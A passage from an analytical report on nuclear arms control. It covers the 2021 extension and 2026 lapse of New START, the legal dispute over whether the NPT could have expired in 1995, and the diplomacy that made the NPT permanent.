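A lapse is therefore not always harmless while a successor is under negotiation. Neither side rushed to build weapons in 1977 or 2009, when both wanted the next agreement and neither had much to gain by exceeding the old limits. But negotiations alone did not protect the limits in 1986, when Reagan abandoned SALT II while American and Soviet negotiators were discussing deep cuts in Geneva.

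Officials and commentators also misjudged how soon a successor would arrive. SALT II came late and never took effect. New START took more than a year when people had expected weeks. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, but approval required a two-thirds majority, so seven changed votes would have defeated the treaty and left no date for inspections to resume.

The harm from the 2009 gap is hard to measure because it consisted mostly of missing information. Satellites could still photograph missile silos and submarines in port, but could not show how many warheads a missile carried, which American inspectors had been able to check until START ended.

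## New START, from extension in 2021 to lapse in 2026

New START restored inspections in April 2011, sixteen months after START I ended. The United States and Russia extended it in February 2021, two days before it was due to expire, and let it lapse in February 2026. The treaty allowed only one extension, which they had already used, and by 2026 most of the inspection system had stopped working.

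### Three limits and eighteen inspections a year

Article II of the *New START Treaty* set three limits, which each side had to meet within seven years, by 5 February 2018:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

The third limit stopped either side from keeping a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Both governments announced that they had met all three limits on time.

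The treaty counted the warheads mounted on each missile. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber can carry 16 to 20 nuclear weapons, because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers. It did not count warheads in storage. Each side could therefore keep thousands of warheads outside the limits and add some of them to its missiles if the treaty ended.

To check the numbers, each side could carry out 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes how they worked at a missile or submarine base. The host declared how many warheads were on each missile, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted for themselves. The host could cover the warheads to protect secrets, as long as the inspectors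 could still count them. The other eight inspections, "Type Two", were at places that held only non-deployed equipment.

Inspecting ten missiles a year made cheating risky, even though the sample was small. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than declared, and inspectors chose missiles at random, ten inspections would expose at least one false declaration about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Twenty inspections over two years would do so about 88 per cent of the time.

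The inspections depended on regular exchanges of data. Twice a year each government declared its totals, broken down by base. In between, it notified the other when a missile or bomber moved or changed status, for example when missiles were removed from a submarine before long repairs. American monitors did not return to the Votkinsk plant, but Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left it. The two sides also exchanged recordings from up to five missile tests a year. A Bilateral Consultative Commission met at least twice a year to settle disputes.

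By 1 February 2023, according to official totals, the two sides had carried out 328 inspections, exchanged 25,449 notifications and held 19 meetings of the commission. Each side was allowed 18 inspections a year, so 328 is slightly more than nine years' worth. They carried out almost all the inspections they were entitled to until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020.

### A ten-year term and one extension

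Article XIV gave the treaty a term of ten years, unless a new agreement replaced it sooner. If either side raised the question of an extension, both had to consider it together, but neither had to agree. Any extension could last "no more than five years", whereas START I had allowed repeated five-year extensions.

In 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by the full five years at once. The extension clause does not specify whether they could have extended it by two years and later by the other three, but their choice made the question irrelevant. The Congressional Research Service's *Extension of New START Central Limits* (2026), written for Congress three weeks before the treaty ended, states that the treaty's provisions did not allow an extension beyond 5 February 2026.

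The United States and Russia could still legally prolong the limits by amending the treaty or signing a new one. But when the U.S. Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further arms reduction agreements could be made only as treaties. The 2021 extension under Article XIV needed no new vote because the Senate had already approved that clause. After that, a president who wanted to keep the limits had to either persuade two-thirds of the Senate or make a political promise with no legal force.

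### How the 2021 extension came about

In 2020, the first Trump administration saw the approaching deadline as a chance for a wider agreement. American and Russian officials met several times. Washington wanted a freeze on warheads and raised possible limits on Russia's nonstrategic nuclear weapons, the shorter-range ones that New START left out. It also wanted China to join the talks, but China declined, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. The year ended without a deal.

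Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. His administration dropped the conditions and offered a five-year extension, which Defense Daily called "no-strings-attached". The State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021) contains the diplomatic notes exchanged in Moscow on 26 January, in which the American embassy proposed the new end date in one sentence and the Russian foreign ministry accepted it. The extension took effect on 3 February, after both governments confirmed that their domestic procedures were complete.

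Biden's officials defended the extension as a way to gain time. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called it "only the beginning" and promised to pursue arms control covering all of Russia's nuclear weapons and to address China's growing arsenal, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*.

The two sides began a Strategic Stability Dialogue in 2021. The Americans wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, while the Russians also wanted to discuss missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear weapons. The dialogue ended in 2022 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, little more than a year into the five-year extension. The two governments did not negotiate on a successor again before New START expired.

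A shorter extension might have kept more pressure on the United States and Russia, but the war would probably have ended the talks under any timetable. The longer extension at least kept the legal limits in force through the first four years of the war, when the two governments could hardly have agreed on a renewal.

### The loss of inspections and data before expiry

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. The United States decided in June 2022 not to extend the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia it planned an inspection. The next day Russia exempted all its facilities from inspection, arguing that Western travel and visa restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States.

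Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and his government gave formal notice a week later. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, he set two conditions for resuming: the United States had to end its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain had to join arms control talks. The United States could not meet the second condition by itself, and neither condition concerned how it had carried out the treaty.

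Russia stopped sending data and notifications on the day of its notice. In March, the State Department told Moscow that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. The United States then withheld its own data and, from 1 June, most notifications, calling these steps lawful countermeasures. A countermeasure would normally break an obligation, but a state may take one in response to another state's breach, to press it to comply. Both governments still insisted that they were keeping to the numerical limits.

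Russia's compliance with the limits is less certain than either government's promises suggest. In March 2022 Russia declared 1,474 warheads on 526 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. That was only 76 warheads below the limit of 1,550. In its report on 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale, but judged that it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times.

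The same officials did not think this threatened American security, but they could not resolve the doubt with satellites alone. The State Department conceded that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty either, but said they would have been "uniquely valuable" in judging whether Russia complied. In December 2024 Russia repeated that it would keep to the limits for the rest of the treaty's term, but declined to discuss the American concerns.

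### The deadline of February 2026

On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to observe the three limits for one year after the treaty expired. He said the offer would work only if the United States "acts in a similar spirit" and does nothing to upset the existing balance of deterrence. He did not offer to let inspectors back in or to resume data exchanges.

Trump said in October that Putin's offer sounded "like a good idea". But in January he told The New York Times, "If it expires, it expires", and said that he would get a better agreement and that China should be part of it. On 20 January the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the two sides had not yet held any talks about the expiring treaty (The Washington Times, 2026). The United States never formally answered Putin's offer, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February.

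The deadlines of 2021 and 2026 put different things at risk. In 2021, a lapse would have ended a treaty whose inspections had stopped less than a year earlier, for an unrelated reason. The alternative was a binding five-year extension that required only one exchange of notes. In 2026, the alternative to a lapse was a one-year promise, without inspections, from Russia, which had already stopped carrying out much of the treaty. China's nuclear arsenal had also grown. The Pentagon puts China's stockpile in the low 600s, nearly three times its 2020 size, and expects it to reach about 1,000 by 2030, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear risks.

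Russia also seems to have cared more than the United States about keeping the limits in 2026. Putin had asked for them to continue, while Trump was ready to see them go, so the United States had the better fallback if there was no agreement, at least in Trump's view. He could have asked for something in return for agreeing, such as new inspections or a complete exchange of data. Supporters of an extension had proposed this, because figures gathered before 5 February would have given both sides a baseline for the following year. But the United States never formally replied, so it did not test what Russia would have conceded.

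### What the lapse ended

Much of what people regretted losing when New START lapsed in February 2026 had stopped years earlier. The table separates the parts of the treaty that still worked from those that remained only as formal rights.

| Part of the arrangement | Position just before the lapse | Position after it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on deployed forces | Legally binding; Russian warhead total unconfirmed | No legal limit |
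| On-site inspections | None since March 2020 | No right to demand them |
| Twice-yearly data | Both sides stopped in 2023 | No duty to provide them |
| Notifications of changes | Russia stopped in February 2023; the United States withheld them from June | No duty to provide them |
| Consultative commission | Russia refused to meet | No commission |
| Ban on interfering with satellites | In force | No ban under New START |
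| Notice of missile launches | Owed under a separate 1988 agreement | Unaffected |

The main loss was the legal limits, and the second was probably the ban on interfering with satellites. Since 2023 the United States had relied on satellites and other national technical means to monitor Russian forces, and Article X had forbidden Russia to jam them or hide its missiles from them. The ABM Treaty had filled a similar gap in 1977, but the United States left it in 2002.

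Some smaller rules also ended when the treaty lapsed. New START had barred each side from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory and from transferring them to another country. It had also barred both sides from turning missile silos into launchers for missile defence interceptors, or the reverse.

Two older agreements do not depend on New START. When the State Department (2023) cut off other notifications to Russia, it confirmed that it would still give notice of long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement and of major strategic exercises under a 1989 agreement. These notices help each side avoid mistaking a test for an attack, but they do not include the number of warheads the other has deployed.

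The lapse also ended duties that the American executive had to Congress. While the treaty was in force, the executive had to report to the Senate each year on how both sides were carrying it out, certify that American satellites could monitor Russia, and warn of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits. The State Department's findings about 2024 come from one of those yearly reports, and without such reports the public would know less about Russian forces. NTI has urged Congress to write similar requirements into the annual defence bill.

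The parts of the treaty that had already stopped operating still had some value. While the treaty was in force, the United States could call Russia's refusal to host inspectors a violation and demand that it end, and a Russian government that changed its mind could have let the inspectors back in under rules that both sides already knew. After the lapse, the two sides would have to negotiate those rules again. The protocol and its annexes specify which bases inspectors may visit and what they may look at there. Agreeing on such details took months in 2009 and 2010, when the two governments were on much better terms.

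### The case for letting it go and the case for keeping it

Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a two-party treaty had become bad for the United States because it capped American forces but not China's, which were growing. In 2023 a congressional commission had warned that the country would soon face two rivals with nuclear forces roughly the size of its own, and had recommended preparing to put more warheads on existing missiles. To do this on any significant scale, the United States would have to reverse steps it had taken to comply with New START, such as removing warheads from its land-based missiles and converting some submarine tubes and bombers so they could not carry nuclear weapons.

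Opponents of Putin's offer added that it included no verification. It also left out Russia's nonstrategic weapons and several new systems, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone. In a letter to Rubio in January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) accused Russia of repeatedly violating the treaty and exploiting its terms while the United States stayed constrained.

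That accusation is fair about inspections and data, but the evidence that Russia exceeded the numerical limits is weaker. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, and the excess it suspected in 2024 was small. The limits seem to have constrained Russia about as much as the United States, though neither government can say exactly how much.

Supporters of the limits thought the United States would lose more than it gained by letting them lapse. They argued that while Russia was capped, American planners could decide how to respond to China without also worrying about new Russian deployments. Both countries have reserve warheads that they could load onto missiles, and some supporters believed Russia could do this faster. NTI warns that without data or a regular channel for questions, each side will plan for the worst case, which can lead both to build more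 than they need.

Supporters and opponents of Putin's one-year offer disagreed less about that year than their language suggests. Some opponents expected the United States to need several years to load more warheads. If so, a one-year promise would have delayed little as long as preparations could continue, and supporters insisted that they could. The opponents had a better argument about what would happen after that year. One wrote that an extension could "create a political dynamic in which recurring renewals become expected". The long informal observance of SALT II gives this fear some basis, though Reagan ended it when he chose to, and a later president could do the same.

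The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that operating and modernizing American nuclear forces could cost more than $95 billion a year. Trump has complained about the "tremendous amounts of money" spent on nuclear weapons and said he hoped all three powers could spend less. An arms build-up would make that harder, even if it brought bargaining power.

### One-sided restraint after February

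On the day the treaty ended, Trump wrote on social media that the United States should negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one. His officials called for talks with both Russia and China.

It was unclear whether the old limits still applied in practice. Press reports described an understanding, reached during talks in Abu Dhabi, that both sides would keep to them for six more months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, replied that only a formal extension was conceivable, although the treaty no longer provided for one. On 11 February Russian officials announced that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Five days later Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, was asked about a "gentlemen's agreement" with Moscow. According to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says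 No ‘Gentlemen’s Agreement’ with Russia* (2026), he answered, "I know of no such agreement", and added that the matter was still up to the president.

Only Russia promised restraint in 2026, whereas both governments had done so in 1977. Washington got roughly what Putin had offered in September without promising anything itself, which may be why it saw no need to answer him. The arrangement is fragile because Russia can drop its pledge whenever it decides that the United States has exceeded a limit, and Russia no longer receives the American data it would need to check. Even in 2024 the State Department could not rule out that Russia had slightly exceeded a limit, so neither government is likely to notice quickly if the other adds a few dozen warheads.

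### The Shenzhen summit and the hope for wider talks

Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, nine and a half months after the treaty lapsed. It was the first three-way meeting of the countries' leaders and lasted a little over an hour, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Trump had promoted it as a chance to pursue limits on nuclear weapons.

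The three leaders issued a short declaration, which the Global Times printed in full in *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In its fourth point, they repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The other points concern United Nations reform, fuel supplies, and the immunity of state officials from international courts.

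Trump, Xi and Putin set no date for the dialogue and announced no talks on reducing or limiting their arsenals, according to the Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, promised that the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. Trump called arms cuts "psychologically very difficult" for leaders, according to CNA's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, had said the meeting could at best begin a process leading to sustained negotiations.

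Those who favoured letting New START lapse hoped this would help bring China into a wider agreement. The Shenzhen meeting slightly supports that hope, because China joined both other powers in promising nuclear dialogue. But China had already discussed nuclear risks with the Biden administration in late 2023, while New START was in force, and no further talks followed. Trump had also been pressing for a three-way treaty since his first term, so he might well have sought the Shenzhen meeting even if New START had still been in force.

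The treaty's expiry was also weak leverage over China. China was never a party, so it lost no rights when the treaty ended and had no reason to make concessions for a renewal. It has long refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* puts that arsenal at a little over 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, counting those in storage. The lapse could put pressure on China only indirectly, if Beijing came to fear the weapons the United States was now free to deploy. Such a build-up would take years, and China might respond by building more weapons.

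Supporters of extension cannot claim much success either. Blinken expected the five years after 2021 to produce an agreement on all Russian nuclear weapons, but the dialogue that followed broke down in the second year. The extension did keep both arsenals under a legal cap for those five years, even while the two governments were barely speaking. By late November 2026, the lapse had led to a promise of talks, with no date set.

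## Would the NPT have lapsed without a decision in 1995?

New START's text set its end date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect on 5 March 1970, left its duration to be decided by a conference of its members in 1995. Governments and lawyers disagreed about what would happen if the conference failed to decide.

The NPT treats its members differently according to whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states make them. The others promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify this. Every member may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Under Article VI, every member must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament, a duty that falls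 mainly on the five.

### The two paragraphs of Article X

The first paragraph of Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests". The member must explain those events to the other members and to the UN Security Council. A state that faces a serious threat can therefore leave on its own, however long the treaty lasts.

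Article X.2 calls for a conference 25 years after the treaty's entry into force to decide whether the treaty will continue indefinitely or "be extended for an additional fixed period or periods". The decision needs a majority of all the parties, so staying away has the same effect as voting no. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so the decision needed 90 votes. Article X.2 has no rule for what happens if the conference never meets or cannot reach a majority.

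### How the drafters reached a compromise

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the treaty, and both originally wanted it to last indefinitely. Neither their separate drafts of 1965 nor the identical drafts they presented in August 1967 had an end date. This was normal for arms control treaties at the time. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water also had unlimited duration and a similar withdrawal clause.

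Several states that would have to give up nuclear weapons objected to a permanent treaty. An Italian delegate compared it to "an iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed, and West Germany was also opposed. George Bunn (1994), an American lawyer who had worked on the treaty, explains that both countries relied on their alliance with the United States instead of their own nuclear weapons, and that the alliance was not permanent. Switzerland wanted a fixed term, with a conference at the end to decide on renewal. It argued that states without nuclear weapons could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to disarm.

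In October 1967 Italy proposed a form of tacit renewal. The treaty would have a first term of some number of years and would then renew automatically for further terms of the same length. Any government could leave at the end of a term by giving six months' notice, without claiming that its supreme interests were in danger, and the treaty would continue among the rest.

The American and Soviet co-chairmen of the talks presented the current Article X as a compromise on 18 January 1968. The American delegate told the other negotiators that the conference after 25 years would meet "to decide how much longer the treaty should continue". Egypt's delegate replied in February that his country could accept the new paragraph provided that other states generally supported it and that it "cannot in any way make possible the termination of the treaty" after 25 years.

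### Expiry or continuation

The dispute became public in 1988. In June the Indian prime minister, Rajiv Gandhi, told the UN General Assembly that the NPT "expires in 1995". India had never joined the treaty, and Gandhi wanted a new one that would bind the nuclear powers to eliminate their weapons by 2010. In October Nigeria, a member of the treaty, also described it as expiring in 1995. Nigeria wanted a legally binding promise that the nuclear powers would not use nuclear weapons against members that had none, and warned that without that promise some states might have no incentive to endorse an extension.

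Thomas Graham argued in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989) that the treaty would not lapse but would continue until a majority decided otherwise, even if members boycotted the conference or could not agree. Graham was general counsel of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency but was giving his own views. According to Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, he later visited more than 50 countries to win votes for a permanent treaty.

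Graham argued from the text that Article X.2 lets the conference choose how long to continue the treaty, but not end it immediately. If a majority of the members could not end the treaty at the conference, it would be odd for them to end it by failing to agree. He also relied on Egypt's statement, and noted that no country in the negotiations had argued that the treaty would end after its first 25 years.

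The dates also support his view. The conference could not meet until the 25 years were over, and it opened on 17 April 1995, six weeks after the anniversary on 5 March. If the treaty had expired on the anniversary, the delegates would have been debating whether to continue a treaty that no longer existed. It must therefore have lasted at least long enough for them to hold the conference.

The passages Graham quotes from the Indian and Nigerian statements contain no legal argument, but there is a reasonable one that the treaty would have lapsed. People normally extend something that would otherwise end, and the phrase "additional fixed period" suggests that the first 25 years were also a fixed period. The drafters also dropped a clause for unlimited duration because some states would not accept it. If a deadlock kept the treaty in force without limit, those states would be bound by the unlimited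 term they had refused, and supporters of a permanent treaty could get one without a majority by blocking every proposal for a fixed term.

Graham could answer that a treaty that continues after a deadlock is not yet permanent, since a majority could still vote later to set an end date. But Article X.2 provides for only one conference, and it is unclear how the members would hold that vote once the conference had closed.

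Given the calendar, the treaty could not have expired on the anniversary itself. But a weaker version of the Indian and Nigerian claim is still possible, that the treaty stayed in force during the conference and would have lapsed if the conference had closed without a decision. The drafting history does not clearly settle this. Egypt's statement is evidence of how one government understood the clause. The American delegate's words show that he expected the treaty to last more than 25 years, but he did not mention a deadlock.

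Scholars of the negotiations also disagreed. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who had taken part in them, concluded that the conference apparently had no legal power to terminate the treaty. Georges Fischer, in a 1971 book, called the text ambiguous but thought it allowed a majority to end the treaty after 25 years. Graham tried to reconcile this with his own view by reading Fischer as saying that a majority could set a later end date, but that is not the most natural reading of Fischer's sentence. Even on Fischer's account, only a majority could end the treaty, so it does not support the position of India and Nigeria.

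Graham probably had the better case. Article X.2 does not state that the NPT ends if the conference fails, and without such a provision the Vienna Convention would normally require all the parties to consent to end the treaty. But no court or UN body had ruled on this argument, and a government planning its defence would not have wanted to depend on it.

Nigeria tried to get an official answer. Dhanapala and Rydell (2005), in *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT*, report that it asked for a legal interpretation from the UN Secretariat during the preparations for the 1995 conference, but the other members did not agree. Jayantha Dhanapala, a Sri Lankan diplomat, was the president of the conference. Nigeria then obtained a weaker measure from the UN General Assembly, a resolution in *General and complete disarmament* (1994) that invited the members to send in their own interpretations for the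 Secretary-General to compile. The compilation could not resolve the disagreement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Documents of the Conference* lists background papers on Articles I to VII and none with Article X in its title, although one entry is listed only as "Note by the Secretariat".

### The danger of a two-year extension

Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries outside the Cold War alliances, wanted to use the conference to obtain a treaty banning all nuclear tests. They proposed that if there was no test ban by 1995, the conference should extend the NPT for only a short time, such as two years, and then another extension conference should be held.

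A short extension was attractive partly because the conference could not easily impose conditions. Graham argued that it could choose only the length of the extension, and that any new substantive condition would require an amendment. On his reading, the conference could lawfully extend the treaty for two years, but not for 25 years on condition that the nuclear powers stopped testing. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, Zimbabwe used a similar argument against the United States and Russia, objecting that the "indefinite and unconditional" extension they favoured amounted to rewriting the first option in Article X.2.

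Bunn warned that the two-year plan could end the treaty. Article X.2 provides for "a conference" on extension. No other clause provides for a second extension conference, and he thought there was a strong case that holding one would be illegal. If the 1995 conference extended the NPT by two years and decided nothing else, the treaty might therefore end in 1997, even if nearly every member wanted to keep it.

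Graham's default rule applied only if the members made no decision. A two-year extension in 1995 would have been a decision, and Graham agreed that the treaty would end when a single fixed period ran out, so his rule would not have kept it in force after 1997. On his reading, deadlock in 1995 was therefore safer for the treaty than a vote to extend it for two years.

The members could have tried to amend the treaty before 1997. But an amendment needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors, so any party in either group could have blocked one. The same states and a majority of the parties must then ratify the amendment, and it binds only the parties that ratify it. This would have been hard to complete in two years. The members might have held a second extension conference despite the legal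 objection, but a government that wanted to leave could then have argued that the treaty no longer bound it.

Suspending the 1995 conference would have been safer, because a resumed session would arguably have been part of the same conference and so avoided the objection to a second one. Suspension would also have postponed the vote, so the states without nuclear weapons would have kept their bargaining power. Bunn thought that without agreement on at least the main terms of a test ban, there might not be enough votes for anything but suspension.

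### What "periods" could mean

Bunn found a way to keep some pressure on the nuclear powers without this risk, based on the plural "periods". Two consecutive periods of 25 years are equivalent to one of 50, so if the drafters meant only that, the plural added nothing. Lawyers presume that drafters do not add useless words, so Bunn looked for another meaning in the drafting history.

He concluded that the drafters had taken the idea of successive terms from Italy's proposal but had rejected its easy exit for individual states. They had instead allowed what he called "group withdrawal", in which the members could together decline to begin another term. The 1995 conference could therefore approve a series of 25-year periods, each following the last automatically unless a later conference voted to stop. The later conference would not be a second extension conference, because the members would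 already have made the basic decision to extend in 1995.

This explains the plural well, but Article X.2 does not mention a power to stop the series, so Bunn had to assume that the 1995 conference could create one. Graham also thought successive periods were lawful, but in his example the members would meet every 25 years to certify that the treaty was working well and should continue. South Africa proposed something similar in January 1995, with a positive vote before each new period. Venezuela wanted one period of 25 years followed by another extension conference, and its proposal faced the same legal objection as the two-year plan.

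The difference between Bunn's version and South Africa's would matter if a later vote was deadlocked, as the table shows.

| Outcome in 1995 | If the members later cannot agree |
|---|---|
| Indefinite extension | The treaty continues |
| One fixed period, such as two years, or the 10 to 15 that Nigeria suggested | The treaty ends with the period |
| Successive periods unless a majority stops them (Bunn) | The next period begins |
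| Successive periods, each needing a positive vote (South Africa) | The treaty ends with the current period |
| No decision | Disputed from the start |

### What states had reason to prepare for

For most members, the main benefit of the NPT was the assurance that their rivals would not build nuclear weapons either. A state that doubted the treaty would survive had to consider what those rivals might do after it ended. Graham thought a known end date would push states to be ready to obtain nuclear weapons as soon as the treaty expired. Bunn expected states to prepare in the same way during a short extension, especially the many that already had the expertise and industry for a weapons programme.

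Much of this preparation would have been legal, because the treaty allows civilian nuclear programmes under inspection, and these can provide trained engineers and material also useful for a bomb. Suppose two neighbours each need four years to build a weapon from nothing, and the treaty might end in two. If one uses its civilian programme to do half the work before the treaty ends and the other waits until then to begin, the first will have a weapon two years before the other. Each therefore has a reason to start early, even if both would rather the treaty continued. This is the last-period problem again, except that the states do not need to break the agreement before it ends.

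The danger extended beyond states hostile to the treaty. Bunn thought that even Japan and South Korea might eventually feel a need for nuclear weapons if North Korea still refused full inspections by 1995. He also named seven governments, including those of Sweden, Brazil and Taiwan, that had pulled back from weapons programmes under the influence of the treaty and the pressure it legitimised.

### Who gained from each reading

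On the Indian and Nigerian reading, the treaty would expire without a majority, so the nuclear powers and their allies had to find 90 votes to save it. This gave more leverage to states that wanted disarmament or security guarantees in return for their votes. On Graham's reading, the treaty would continue anyway and the 90 votes were needed only to make it permanent, which gave more leverage to states that were content with the treaty as it was.

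Low attendance was also more dangerous if the treaty could expire. Bunn assumed there would be 170 members, so a decision would require 86 votes. If only 80 per cent of the members attended, any proposal would need the support of about 63 per cent of the 136 present. With the actual membership of 178, a boycott by 89 states would have made a decision impossible even if all the others agreed. Such a boycott would have left the treaty in force on Graham's reading but ended it on the other.

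The states without nuclear weapons had some leverage on either reading of the treaty, because the nuclear powers wanted it to become permanent, not just to survive. Selezneva reproduces an estimate from before the conference in which 79 countries firmly favoured indefinite extension, 11 short of a majority, and another 37 were leaning towards it. A state could threaten to vote for a 25-year extension instead of threatening to let the treaty lapse. This was more believable, because many of the states demanding disarmament also relied on the treaty to restrain their neighbours.

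Exporters of nuclear equipment could weaken the threat of a lapse further. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group provided most of the supply and sold it only under inspection. Bunn suggested that if these suppliers announced they would keep their restrictions even without the NPT, some developing countries would see less value in ending it. After a lapse, those countries would then face the same limits on trade but lose the promises they had received in the treaty.

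By the time the conference met, few members wanted the treaty to end. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the task as deciding how long to extend it, not whether to. The members had also agreed to drop the least popular proposal and vote again if none had a majority, which made a deadlock less likely. *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh 1995) records that delegates from 175 countries agreed by consensus on 11 May 1995 to extend the NPT indefinitely, as part of a package of decisions. Their agreement left Graham's view untested.

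## How the NPT was made permanent, and what was promised in return

By the first week of May 1995, the supporters of a permanent NPT seemed to have the majority they needed. They still gave the other members two further decisions and a resolution on the Middle East, mainly because the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, wanted an outcome that no member would vote against. Members have argued ever since about whether the non-nuclear states got enough in return.

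### The campaign for votes

Eight months earlier, the supporters had looked likely to fail. Barely half of the parties came to a preparatory meeting in September 1994, and every absence from the conference would count against an extension. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020), an oral history from the Wilson Center, records a 2018 meeting at which former negotiators compared their memories. Michael Weston, who had led the British delegation, called the lobbying campaign after the September meeting the most extensive he had ever known. The supporters even brought in governments that had no representatives in New York.

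Thomas Graham, who led the American effort, took his case to governments in their capitals because he worried that many ambassadors in New York made policy on their own. According to the oral history, the White House asked Mexico's leaders to silence the head of their delegation and Venezuela's leaders to remove theirs. The Canadian ambassador, Christopher Westdal, later admitted that "of course pressure was applied".

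The nuclear powers also made concessions before the conference opened. In the talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States dropped its demand for a right to leave after ten years, and Britain and France stopped insisting on a right to test in exceptional circumstances. On 11 April, the UN Security Council passed a resolution on security assurances for the NPT's non-nuclear members. Many non-aligned states had wanted a legally binding guarantee and thought the resolution inadequate.

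Grigory Berdennikov, a Russian negotiator, recalled that talking to delegates in the first week did not produce enough support. The supporters then began collecting co-sponsors for a written proposal, with Canada gathering the signatures. If more than half of the parties signed, everyone would know the result before any vote.

### South Africa's proposal and the Bandung meeting

On 19 April, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, announced that his country would support indefinite extension. He also called for a stronger review process and a declaration of principles to serve as a "yardstick" for judging whether states kept their promises. South Africa had given up its own nuclear weapons, and Nelson Mandela's government had great standing among developing countries. Many non-aligned delegates disliked South Africa's position but found it hard to oppose because of what participants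 called the "Mandela effect".

The participants still disagree about who thought of the principles. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian adviser, traced them to a conversation with the South African diplomat Peter Goosen at a pool table near Southampton, and said the two had finished a draft the day before the conference. Abdul Minty, who advised the South African delegation, replied that such diplomats had no authority for those talks and that the idea came from a debate he had led inside South Africa. Both men were recalling their own roles more than twenty years later. If Jurschewsky is right, a government that wanted a permanent treaty helped design the concessions its side would make to get one.

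Ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement met in Bandung, Indonesia, from 25 to 27 April, while the conference was under way. Many favoured extending the treaty in 25-year periods. Graham thought that a united non-aligned position would have made it impossible to win a vote for indefinite extension. But South Africa and Benin argued for indefinite extension, and the ministers went home without a common position, which left each non-aligned government free to decide for itself.

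Developed countries as well as developing ones had doubts about an unconditional extension. Harald Müller, who served on the German delegation, recalled that two offices of the German foreign ministry clashed over indefinite extension. Sweden, Austria and Ireland were reluctant to accept it without something more on disarmament. South Africa's proposal let these governments support a permanent treaty without appearing to excuse the nuclear powers.

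### Three drafts and no agreed way to vote

The conference had three proposals before it on 5 May:

- Canada's draft, with 104 co-sponsors, would extend the treaty indefinitely and add nothing else.
- Mexico's draft would also extend it indefinitely, but called for a test ban, a treaty on fissile material (the plutonium and enriched uranium used in bombs), security assurances and an end to the production of nuclear weapons.
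- Indonesia's draft, on behalf of eleven non-aligned states, would extend it for 25-year periods. Each would follow the last automatically unless a majority voted to stop.

Canada's draft had 104 co-sponsors and needed 90 votes. Even so, Dhanapala and Rydell write that the result was not certain. Members would vote on all three drafts at the same time, and many of Canada's co-sponsors also found Mexico's draft attractive.

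The members also could not agree whether to vote in secret. The non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot, citing the pressure on them, while the Western and Eastern groups wanted a roll call. Some governments that supported indefinite extension also asked for secrecy, to assert their independence. William Potter, an American academic on Kyrgyzstan's delegation, doubted that every state that had pledged its vote would have kept its word in a secret ballot. If fifteen co-sponsors had voted differently and no other state had replaced them, Canada's draft would have failed.

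Delegates never settled the dispute. On 10 May they left it for the conference to resolve if a ballot became necessary, and UN staff prepared for both kinds of ballot.

### How the conference decided without voting

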